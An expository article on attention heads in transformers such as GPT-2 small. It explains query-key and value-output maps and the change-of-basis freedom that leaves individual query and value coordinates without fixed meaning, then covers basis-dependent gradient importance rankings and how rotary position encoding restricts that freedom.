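# Attention heads as recurring units in trained transformers

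## What an attention head computes, and why recurrence is in question

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads. A few kinds of head behave simply enough to have names. A previous-token head, for example, draws mainly on the token just before the current one. Researchers usually find such a head by examining a single trained model. That leaves open whether the head would recur if someone trained the same kind of model again from a different random start, and if so, whether the individual numbers inside it would recur or only the head as a whole.

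### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. GPT-2 and many later language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". In these models, each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. Without that restriction, the model could copy the token it has to predict.

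The model first replaces each token with a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. It then keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can delete something from the stream only by adding its negative. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

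GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part made up of 12 heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each one separately through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve "neuron" for a number that has just passed through such a function on its own, and use "unit" or "dimension" for the coordinates of any other vector. This distinction is useful here because a head also has internal coordinates, which are not neurons.

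MLP layers process information within each position separately, and attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). So if a name in the first sentence of a text affects a prediction in the tenth, some attention head moved that information.

One complication is layer normalisation. Before each attention part and each MLP, the model subtracts the mean of the stream vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Elhage and colleagues point out that every operation in this step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, so they leave layer normalisation out of their formulas for a head. They also leave out the constant bias terms that some models add.

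### One head, step by step

Let x_i be the stream vector at position i, written as a column. Each head in GPT-2 small has four learned matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. The head dimension, d_head, is 64. The head computes its output as follows.

1. It multiplies every stream vector by three of the matrices, which gives each position a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, each a vector of 64 numbers.
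2. For a destination position i and every source position j up to and including i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and divides by the square root of d_head, which is 8. The result is a score.
3. It passes the scores for position i through a softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full table of these weights, A_ij, is the attention pattern.
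4. It averages the value vectors with those weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies the average by W_O, which turns 64 numbers back into 768, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The division in step 2 keeps scores from growing with the size of the head. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the large scores of a large head would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, making training difficult.

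In the original description, the attention part stacks the averages r from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and observe that the product is just a sum:

W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^12 r^12

The arithmetic is the same, but it is now clear that the heads in a layer run in parallel, independently of one another, and that each adds its own output to the stream. This justifies treating a head as a unit in its own right. A head's number is also arbitrary, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. As Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, there is no intrinsic reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models.

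### Four matrices regrouped into two

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and one can eliminate them by substitution. Writing the query and key out in full, the score between destination i and source j is

(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / 8

where the superscript T stands for the transpose. The head's output at position i is likewise

Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

In both formulas the four matrices occur only in pairs. Elhage and colleagues give the pairs names: W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, the query-key map, and W_OV = W_O W_V, the value-output map. Each is a square matrix, 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small. (Ferrando and colleagues write stream vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the factors: their W_QK is W_Q W_K^T and their W_OV is W_V W_O. The content is identical.)

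W_QK is a bilinear form, which means it takes two vectors and returns one number, and is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Doubling either the destination vector or the source vector therefore doubles the score. The entry in row a and column b of W_QK sets how much the product of the destination's a-th coordinate and the source's b-th coordinate adds to the score. If the stream had only two coordinates, and W_QK had a 3 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the score before scaling would be three times the destination's first coordinate times the source's second coordinate. Positions with a large first coordinate would then attend to positions with a large second coordinate, but not necessarily the reverse, because W_QK need not be symmetric.

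W_OV is a linear map that takes the stream vector at a source position and returns the vector the head would add to the destination if it attended only to that source.

The regrouping separates two jobs. Given the stream vectors, W_QK alone determines the attention pattern, and so where information comes from. W_OV determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that this division is principled. One runs a model and saves every attention pattern, then runs it again with the patterns frozen at their saved values. If the model has attention layers but no MLPs, and we ignore layer normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

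The separation also limits what one head can do. In Elhage and colleagues' example, a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". It carries over the same vector from "keep" in both cases, apart from its size, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Nobody runs a model in this regrouped form, because it would be very wasteful. W_QK has 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. The gap reflects the low rank of W_QK. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The matrix in the two-coordinate example above has rank one, because multiplying any vector by it gives a multiple of the same vector. A 768-by-768 matrix could have rank 768, but W_QK is a product that passes through a space of only 64 dimensions, so its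 rank is at most 64. The same is true of W_OV. A matrix is called low-rank when its rank is far below what its size would allow.

A head responds to only a small part of the stream. A source vector can change along at least 704 independent directions without altering any of the scores it receives, and everything the head writes lies within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The 12 heads of one layer could in principle write into separate subspaces that together fill the stream's 768 dimensions, but the model has 144 heads, so heads in different layers must share some of that space if they all use their full width.

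W_QK is also a sum of 64 rank-one matrices, each the product of one row of W_Q with the corresponding row of W_K. One could read each term as a separate test that the head applies, with its own meaning. Whether that reading is sound depends on whether the head's function singles out those 64 terms or many other sets of 64 would give the same sum.

The two maps describe what a head computes, but not how much the rest of the model depends on it. To measure that dependence, researchers use ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output, running the model and measuring how far its predictions shift. Ferrando and colleagues list several replacements, including a vector of zeros, the head's average output over many texts, and its output on a single other text. Zeros can put later layers in a state that never arises in normal use, in which case the measured damage partly reflects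 the strange input. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when other components compensate for its absence.

### Why a second training run raises a question

*Attention Is All You Need* and its successors specify the shapes of a transformer's weight matrices, and training starts with random numbers in them. When *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduced GPT-2 small, which has 124,439,808 parameters, the starting weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, and the draws were about five times smaller for matrices that write into the residual stream. A number called the seed determines these draws, and often the order of the training data as well. It determined both in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410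 million parameters, to study the seed's effect. Runs of the same size shared an architecture, and all runs used the same collection of text.

Two such runs start from unrelated weights and are not expected to end with matching ones, yet they tend to perform about equally well. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at each model size was generally consistent across seeds, with two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters. The runs may have learned the same internal method but stored it under different labels, or they may have learned different methods that predict text equally well. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of relabelling, in which two hidden units of a network are swapped and the weights around them are adjusted to suit. The network computes exactly what it did before, even though its weights differ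 when compared number by number. Because both explanations are consistent with similar accuracy, distinguishing them requires comparing the models' internal parts, after first deciding which parts could match.

Heads are even harder to compare between models of different sizes. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a stream of 1,024 numbers. Each head still has 64 dimensions, but there are 384 heads, and their 1,024-by-1,024 query-key maps cannot be compared entry by entry with the small model's 768-by-768 maps. If a head in the small model has a counterpart in the medium one, the two must resemble each other in something other than their raw matrix entries.

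Whether attention heads recur across models matters a good deal to interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues compare their aim to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, and they hope such work might eventually help to anticipate safety problems in models that do not exist yet. That hope makes little sense unless findings from one model carry over to the next. Trott treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a particular model instance, with its own architecture, starting parameters and training data, and usually want to draw conclusions about language models in general, but the field has no agreed account of when they can legitimately do so. Bali and colleagues ask the practical question of whether two teams using the same architecture and the same data end up with the same attention heads. In their example of a model trained on data about a disease,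 a circuit (a set of components that together carry out some task) that appears in one training run but not in the next is poor evidence about the disease.

Some research doesn't depend on whether heads recur across models. An engineer who wants to know why one deployed model fails can study that model alone, and Trott grants that mapping a circuit in a single model may be enough when that model is the object of interest. But most named heads are interesting because they might be a kind of head that transformers generally develop, including transformers nobody has examined yet.

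The possible units of comparison range from a single weight, to one of the 64 query or value dimensions inside a head, to the whole head with its two maps. The dimensions inside a head are poor candidates because infinitely many other sets of 64 could replace them without changing what the head computes.

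## Why a single query or value dimension has no fixed meaning

The 64 rank-one terms of a head's query-key map are not parts of the head in the way neurons are parts of an MLP layer. The terms depend on a choice of 64 axes. An MLP layer is tied to the axes that define its neurons, but a few lines of algebra show that nothing in a head's function ties its queries, keys or values to particular axes.

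### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. The 64 numbers in a query are its coordinates along 64 axes, and different axes would give different numbers for the same query. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training procedure treats its axes differently from other possible axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture makes the features a model learns more likely to line up with the axes.

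Encouragement is hard to check, but the architectural half of the definition has a more precise test. We mix the coordinates of a vector inside the model with an invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, and then try to adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model computes exactly the same function as before. If this works for every invertible matrix, the function doesn't single out the original axes. If it works only for a few special matrices, the function does single them out, up to the changes those matrices make. The test doesn't cover training, where an optimiser that keeps a separate running record for each weight can favour some axes even when the function does not.

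The simplest case is two matrices in a row, W_2 W_1 x, with nothing between them. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W_1 with g W_1 and W_2 with W_2 g^-1 leaves the product unchanged, so the intermediate vector W_1 x has no privileged basis. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of weight changes that preserve a network's function, starts from this example.

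An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately between its two matrices, so a later matrix can't always undo the effect of mixing the coordinates. Suppose the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two hidden coordinates have the values 1 and -1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the first coordinate is instead replaced by the sum of the two before ReLU is applied, the values are 0 and -1. ReLU turns both into 0, and no later matrix can recover the 1.

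Some changes still leave the output the same. If the same function acts on every coordinate, the neurons can be renumbered. Zhao and colleagues add that ReLU also allows each neuron to be scaled up by a positive factor if its outgoing weights are scaled down to match, and that tanh, an S-shaped function, allows a neuron's sign to be flipped. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows only renumbering. None of these changes mixes one neuron with another. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, concludes that the nonlinearity rules out every change. That overlooks renumbering and, for ReLU, rescaling, but he is right that neurons cannot be mixed. Individual neurons are therefore better defined than the intermediate coordinates in W_2 W_1 x, which can be mixed with one another.

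The attention pattern also has a privileged basis. Each entry in a row is the weight on the value vector from one source position. Mixing the entries for positions 3 and 7 would no longer give the weight for either position, and there is no learned matrix next to the softmax to absorb the change. The model's input and output vectors with one entry per word have a privileged basis for a similar reason.

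Elhage and colleagues classify the residual stream as having no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Layer normalisation limits which transformations are possible, because they have to preserve each vector's mean and standard deviation. According to Van Nierop, the rotations that meet this condition are those that keep the all-ones direction fixed. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) allows only permutations of the stream's coordinates. Which transformations are possible depends largely on how one stores layer normalisation's learned rescaling. Storing it as a separate factor for each coordinate allows permutations but not general rotations, which become possible once one folds the rescaling into the next matrix. In either case, the same transformation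 has to apply across the whole model, since all layers add to the same stream.

Elhage and colleagues also list the queries, keys, values and weighted averages of values as having no privileged basis. No nonlinear function acts on their individual coordinates. Queries and keys are used only in a dot product with each other, and values are only averaged across positions and then multiplied by W_O. Heads are therefore much more like the two-matrix example than like an MLP layer.

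Having privileged axes is different from being interpretable. Elhage and colleagues had good reason to expect MLP neurons to be interpretable, since their axes are privileged, but found it much harder to form hypotheses about them than about attention heads. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Conversely, researchers have learned a lot from word embeddings (vectors that represent words), whose axes are not privileged, without assuming that any single coordinate means anything.

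Sparsity, where most coordinates are zero or nearly so, is different from having privileged axes. The two often occur together because ReLU privileges its axes and tends to produce sparse vectors, but tanh also privileges its axes and almost never gives an exact zero. If a head's queries were mostly zeros, that might be a clue about how training went, but rotating the queries and keys together would fill in the zeros without changing what the head computes.

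### The change-of-basis freedom of a head

Let M be any invertible 64-by-64 matrix. Replace the key matrix W_K by M W_K, and the query matrix W_Q by M^-T W_Q, where M^-T is the transpose of the inverse of M. The query-key map becomes

(M^-T W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^-1 M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

so every score is the same as before, and with it the attention pattern. The inverse is needed to cancel the change on the key side, and the transpose because the query matrix enters the product transposed. A change of units works the same way: if one records keys in centimetres instead of metres, their numbers grow by a factor of 100, and the query numbers have to shrink by 100 to keep the dot product fixed.

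The value and output matrices have a freedom of their own. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix N, replace W_V by N W_V and W_O by W_O N^-1. Then

(W_O N^-1)(N W_V) = W_O W_V

and the value-output map is unchanged. N need not have anything to do with M, and each head can have its own pair. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* states the same result in the language of groups, with one copy of the invertible matrices for a head's queries and keys and another for its values and outputs.

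François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give a smaller freedom for queries and keys, allowing only rotations and reflections. They multiply the query and key matrices by the same matrix S, so S^T S must equal the identity to preserve dot products. They remark that a general invertible matrix would need a compensating change in how dot products are measured. Using M^-T on the query side and M on the key side makes that compensation inside the weights, so any invertible M preserves the dot products. Their version is the special case in which M is a rotation or reflection, because then M^-T equals M.

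GPT-2's heads also have biases, constant vectors that the model adds after multiplying by W_Q, W_K and W_V. Elhage and colleagues handle a bias by giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which turns the bias into one more column of the weight matrix. Each transformation applies to every column of its weight matrix, so the query bias b_Q becomes M^-T b_Q, the key bias b_K becomes M b_K, and the value bias b_V becomes N b_V. The bias added after W_O does not change.

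Biases bring some additional freedom. With them, the score before scaling is

x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms do not involve the source position j, so they add the same number to every score in a row. This does not change the softmax, a symmetry that Zhao and colleagues also list, so b_K could be set to zero in every head of GPT-2 without affecting the model's output. Attention weights sum to one, so the value bias b_V adds the constant vector W_O b_V at every position, and the output bias could add that vector instead.

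### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and a head has two query and key dimensions. Let W_Q have rows (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and let W_K have rows (0,1,0) and (1,0,1). The query-key map W_Q^T W_K then has rows (0,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,0,0).

Let M have rows (1,1) and (0,1). Multiplying W_K by M adds the second row of W_K to the first, which gives rows (1,1,1) and (1,0,1). Multiplying W_Q by M^-T, which has rows (1,0) and (-1,1), gives rows (1,0,0) and (-1,1,0). The new query-key map is the sum of the outer products of each query row with the matching key row. The first pair contributes (1,1,1) to the top row. The second pair contributes (-1,0,-1) to the top row and (1,0,1) to the middle row. The sum has rows (0,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,0,0), which is the same map as before.

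We can do the same with 100 times the second key row added to the first, instead of once. The table shows what all three versions of the head compute for the destination vector (2,1,0) and the source vector (1,3,1). The scores are unscaled.

| Version of the head | Query | Key | First dimension adds | Second dimension adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
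| Second key row added once | (2, -1) | (5, 2) | 10 | -2 | 8 |
| Second key row added 100 times | (2, -199) | (203, 2) | 406 | -398 | 8 |

In the original version, both dimensions appear to favour attention from this destination to this source, the first more strongly. In the second version, the second dimension appears to oppose it. In the third, the two dimensions make very large contributions that almost cancel. The head does the same thing in all three versions, so these descriptions can't all be facts about what it does.

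### Two factorisations with the same product differ by exactly one matrix

Many sets of weights therefore give the same two maps. Conversely, if two heads have the same query-key map, one such matrix M must link them. Without this converse, W_Q and W_K might have further structure that all these changes preserve but that their product does not determine.

Suppose W_Q, W_K and a second pair W_Q', W_K' are all 64-by-768 matrices of full rank, so each has 64 linearly independent rows. Suppose also that W_Q'^T W_K' = W_Q^T W_K.

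1. Multiply both sides on the left by W_Q'. The left side becomes (W_Q' W_Q'^T) W_K'. The bracket is a 64-by-64 matrix, and it is invertible because the rows of W_Q' are independent. Multiplying by its inverse gives W_K' = M W_K, with M = (W_Q' W_Q'^T)^-1 W_Q' W_Q^T.
2. M is invertible. The rank of a product is never higher than the rank of either factor, and W_K' has rank 64, so M must have rank 64 too.
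3. Put M W_K in place of W_K' in the original equation, which gives W_Q'^T M W_K = W_Q^T W_K. Because the rows of W_K are independent, one can cancel W_K on the right. That leaves W_Q'^T M = W_Q^T, or W_Q' = M^-T W_Q.
4. Only one M will do. If M_2 also satisfied W_K' = M_2 W_K, then (M - M_2) W_K would be zero, and cancelling W_K again gives M = M_2.

The same steps work for W_O and W_V. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives a shorter geometric proof. If two factorisations have the same product, the columns of their left factors are two bases of that product's column space, so exactly one matrix converts the first basis into the second.

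The products therefore contain everything the head's function determines (for a head with biases, a couple of constant vectors have to be added). If two heads have equal products, some M and N always turn one into the other, so the heads must agree on any property that stays the same under every choice of M and N. One could in principle calculate such a property from W_QK and W_OV alone. Conversely, a property that one can't calculate from the products must change under some M or N, so it depends on which matrices someone chose to write the head down.

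The proof assumes that a head's matrices have full rank. Matrices filled with independent random numbers have full rank with probability one, so heads start out that way. If training did push a head's matrices below full rank, the freedom would only grow. For example, when a key row is all zeros, its partner query row can be anything. The proof also covers only one head at a time, so it doesn't settle whether a layer's total output could be divided among its heads in some other way. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) addresses that problem by characterising the full symmetry group of multi-head attention.

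### Counting the freedom in GPT-2 small

M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. A small enough change to any of them leaves M invertible, so they can all vary independently. N has another 4,096. Each head therefore has 8,192 degrees of freedom, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 1,179,648 in total.

A dimension count independently confirms the figure of 4,096. W_Q and W_K together contain 98,304 numbers. By a standard formula, the set of 768-by-768 matrices with rank 64 has dimension 64 × (768 + 768 - 64) = 94,208. The difference is 4,096, the number of entries in M, as expected if M accounts for all the freedom to change W_Q and W_K without changing their product.

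Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in GPT-2: the 1,179,648 from the heads plus 293,761 from rotating the residual stream. That is 1.3% of the 117 million parameters he assumes for the model. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, he gets 11.1 million, or 0.7%. His figure of 201 million for a LLaMA model with 65.2 billion parameters is too high, because LLaMA encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which rules out most ways of mixing their dimensions.

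Van Nierop wants to save computation by removing the redundant parameters, but they make up only 1% of the total, so the saving is modest. That percentage is a misleading guide to interpretation, because the redundancy affects every query, key and value coordinate. With a suitable M, for example, the 17th query coordinate can become any combination of the original 64 except the one whose coefficients are all zero.

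### Reading, ablating and averaging single coordinates

Suppose a researcher records the 17th query coordinate of a head over thousands of texts and finds that it is large on French words. This shows that the head's query matrix can pick up something about French, which remains true after a change of basis because M^-T W_Q draws on the same 64-dimensional part of the stream as W_Q. But it doesn't show that the head represents "French or not" as a separate item. In an equivalent head, the 17th coordinate might respond to a mixture of French, capital letters and distance from the start of the text, while French is spread over all 64 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that it doesn't really make sense to look at the "neurons" of keys, queries or values, though they allow that these vectors can be studied in other ways.

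Some quantities that look less arbitrary than a single coordinate also depend on the choice of M. In the table, the length of the key goes from about 3.6 in the original head to 5.4 in the second version and 203 in the third. The angle between two keys, and hence their cosine similarity, can also change. Lengths and angles stay the same if M is a rotation, but many matrices that are not rotations also leave the head's function unchanged. The score between a query and a key does not change, and neither does W_OV x_j, the vector that a source position would contribute to the stream.

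Ablating a coordinate has the same defect. Setting the first query dimension to zero deletes one rank-one term from W_QK. In the small example, this lowers the score from 8 to 2 in the original version, to -2 in the second, and to -398 in the third. Kim proves that, in general, the size of the deleted term (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can take any value from a minimum upward, with no upper limit, depending only on the basis. The minimum is the smallest nonzero singular value of W_QK, which is the least amount by which the matrix stretches a unit vector perpendicular to everything it sends to zero. In the example the minimum is 1, which is the size of the deleted term in the original version; in the third version its size is 141.

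Kim shows that the set of 64 terms stays the same, up to renumbering, only if M has a single nonzero entry in each row and each column, so that it only reorders and rescales the dimensions. This is close to the freedom that a ReLU layer has, but a vanishingly small part of the freedom that a head has. Two researchers who ablate neurons one at a time in equivalent copies of a network can expect to find the same effects under different numbers. If they ablate query dimensions instead, the effects one researcher finds may match none of the other's.

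Averaging the weights of two models can fail even when their heads differ only in sign. If M is minus the identity, every query and key weight in a head changes sign. The signs cancel in the product, so the head works exactly as before, but the average of the original and flipped weights is zero. A head with zero query and key weights gives every pair of positions the same score, so it spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text. Averaging a previous-token head with its flipped copy would therefore produce a head that ignores position and content. The correlation between the 17th query coordinate of one model and the 17th of the other would be -1, even though the heads are functionally the same.

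This does not affect ablations or comparisons of whole heads, because a head's entire output to the residual stream is the same vector whichever basis is used for its queries and values.

### Gradients also depend on the basis

Many researchers measure a head's importance by the gradients of its weights. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, changes as that weight changes. If a head's gradients are large taken together, researchers usually infer that the head matters. Engineers then rank heads by this measure to decide which ones to prune, or remove to make the model smaller.

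Kim's paper argues against inferring a head's importance from the size of its gradient. If W_K becomes M W_K and W_Q becomes M^-T W_Q to compensate, the gradient for W_K is multiplied by M^-T and the gradient for W_Q by M. In the simplest case, all of a head's query weights are multiplied by a number c and its key weights are divided by c. Moving a query weight by a fixed amount is now a proportionally smaller change, so the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c, while the key gradient grows by the same factor. Suppose a head has a query gradient of length 3 and a key gradient of length 4, which combine to 5, like the sides of a right triangle. With c = 10, the lengths become 0.3 and 40, which combine to about 40. The head now looks eight times as important, although its output is the same as before.

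The combined length has a minimum, about 4.9 in this example, but no maximum. Kim proves that, because each head can be rescaled separately, rescaling can put the heads in any order, provided their gradients are not zero. He exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in a layer of DistilBERT, used here as a small text classifier, with scaling factors between 0.159 and 4.53. No prediction changed, and the largest shift in any output score was less than 0.00001, which is rounding error.

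He also ran 66 layer-by-layer checks on classifiers for GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. In each check, he rescaled the heads in one layer, verified that every predicted label stayed the same, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In the median check, only one of the original three remained in the top three. The median was also one for GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

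Kim ranked all the heads of a model by gradient, pruned the bottom 15%, and repeated the procedure on a rescaled copy that made identical predictions. For one sentiment classifier built on the language model ELECTRA, the two lists of 22 pruned heads differed in four places. The model scored 50.92% when pruned by the original ranking, about what guessing would give, and 94.84% when pruned by the rescaled copy's ranking.

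That is the largest gap among 14 such comparisons, and Kim chose the rescalings himself. Released models are less lopsided. Across the eight public checkpoints he examined, balancing the paired matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Milder rescaling also changes the rankings less. Over 324 checks on DistilBERT, the average overlap in the top three was 0.787 for mild rescaling and 0.512 for aggressive rescaling. I would not read the ELECTRA result as an estimate of how wrong a typical gradient ranking is.

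Still, mild rescaling of values and outputs produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase-detection task, though the gap was less than one point on the sentiment task. Some standard compression methods routinely rescale paired weights, so a gradient ranking computed afterwards depends on the scale set during compression. Kim's attention experiments changed only the scale of each head, which is one of the 4,096 dimensions available for queries and keys.

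Several other measures avoid the problem. Ablating whole heads picked the same top three in all 66 checks. Gradients with respect to the model's input do not change, because they depend only on the function the model computes. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient cancels any rescaling, though not a general mixing of coordinates. Kim also constructs a score from the gradients that stays the same for every invertible M. It measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the whole product, and it assigns no importance to individual coordinates because they are not properties of the product. Such a score must not depend on the basis, but meeting that requirement doesn't make it a good score. When Kim balanced the weights first, the two copies always lost the same heads, but losing them could still hurt accuracy.

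Two heads that compute the same function now need not do so after further training. Multiplying a head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c leaves its function unchanged. But if the original and rescaled heads each take one step of gradient descent, their query-key maps generally change by different amounts and in different directions. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) makes the broader point that systems that are functionally equivalent now need not behave the same way under further training. The query-key and value-output products are therefore not enough to predict how a head will change as training continues.

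Rotations are an exception. If M is a rotation, the query and key gradients rotate along with the weights, so plain gradient descent takes the original head and its rotated copy through the same sequence of functions. The starting weights are normally distributed with the same spread for every entry of a matrix, so a rotated set of draws is exactly as probable as the original. For every training run, there is therefore an equally likely run, on the same data in the same order, in which the head computes the same function at every step but its query axes point elsewhere. Under plain gradient descent, knowing what the 17th query dimension responds to in one run gives no information about the 17th in the next, even if the head computes the same function in both.

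## What restricts the freedom in real models

The algebra so far describes a head like GPT-2's, which scores two positions by a plain dot product of query and key. Many current models encode position inside that dot product, which shrinks the set of weight changes that preserve a head's function. The argument about rotated training runs also assumed plain gradient descent, whereas most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size of each weight separately. Adam doesn't alter the set of function-preserving changes, but it can make trained weights line up with particular axes.

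### Rotary encoding ties pairs of coordinates to frequencies

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream before its first layer, which doesn't change the operations inside each head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original transformer's position vectors, which are added the same way, don't affect the change-of-basis freedom.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), now common in large models, acts inside each head. In a 64-dimensional head, it groups the coordinates of each query and key into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own rate. With the usual settings, the fastest rotates one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest needs about 47,000.

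Let R_t be the matrix that turns every plane by t tokens' worth of rotation. The score before scaling is

(R_i q_i)^T (R_j k_j) = q_i^T R_(j-i) k_j

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on where they are in the text. If we now replace W_K by M W_K and W_Q by M^-T W_Q, the middle of the formula becomes M^-1 R_t M. For the scores to stay the same, this must equal R_t at every distance t, which means that M must commute with every rotation: M R_t = R_t M.

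Most matrices fail this test. For example, a head with a single plane might have the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1). The score at distance zero is 0. At a distance where the key has made a quarter turn, the key is (-1, 0) and the score is -1. If we double the first key coordinate and halve the first query coordinate, which would be harmless in GPT-2, the score at distance zero is still 0, but the score after the quarter turn is -0.5. If we instead double both key coordinates and halve both query coordinates, the score after the quarter turn stays at -1.

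We can find every M that works by dividing it into 2-by-2 blocks. A block B that maps one plane to another must satisfy R B = B R', where R and R' are the one-token rotations of the two planes. If the planes rotate at different rates, B must be 0, because no nonzero fixed matrix can convert rotation at one rate into rotation at another. A block that maps a plane to itself must commute with rotations of that plane, so it must be a rotation combined with a rescaling, which takes two numbers to specify. With 32 planes, M has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096.

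*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives the same result. Tran and colleagues prove that the only other freedom in a whole attention layer is to renumber the heads and change the value basis, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same scoring rule. The value-output side keeps all of its 4,096 parameters because rotary encoding does not act on the values. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing models by rotating their internal coordinates, uses the value rotations but not the query-key rotations, which are too few to help.

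Rotary encoding therefore makes the planes privileged, though not the axes within a plane. The ninth plane adds the same amount to a score under every permitted M, so a researcher can record that amount, or delete the plane and measure the damage, and the result won't depend on the choice of basis. The ninth plane also turns at the same rate in every retrained copy of the model, so it makes sense to compare it across seeds. The planes are thus an exception to the claim that nothing smaller than a head is well defined. The 17th query coordinate is still not well defined, because coordinates 17 and 18 together make up the ninth plane and can rotate into each other.

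Lengths and angles remain arbitrary too, since each plane can have its own scale. Yao and colleagues point out that this affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys. KeyDiff compares keys by cosine similarity, so it can discard different keys from two copies of a model that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by how much the scores would change, on average over the model's queries, if one key replaced the other. No permitted M changes this quantity. They also note that describing how a rotary head scores positions requires the family W_Q^T R_t W_K, with one matrix for each distance, rather than the single product W_Q^T W_K.

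The count of 64 assumes that no two planes turn at the same rate. Over short texts, though, the slowest planes turn through similar small angles. In a 64-dimensional head, the two slowest turn about 8 and 10 degrees over 1,024 tokens. Mixing them slightly would barely change any score at that range, so in practice slow planes are less strictly separate than they are in the algebra.

### Partial rotation and unusually large values

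Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the rotated coordinates let attention depend on distance, while the others match content regardless of position. If 16 of 64 coordinates rotate, they form eight planes, which contribute 16 parameters to M. The other 48 can mix freely with one another but not with the rotating ones, which adds 48 × 48 = 2,304 parameters. The total is 2,320, a little over half the original freedom. If the Pythia models rotate a quarter of each head's coordinates, as people usually report, their 64-dimensional heads have this total. Most of the query and key coordinates in such a head would then be as arbitrary as GPT-2's.

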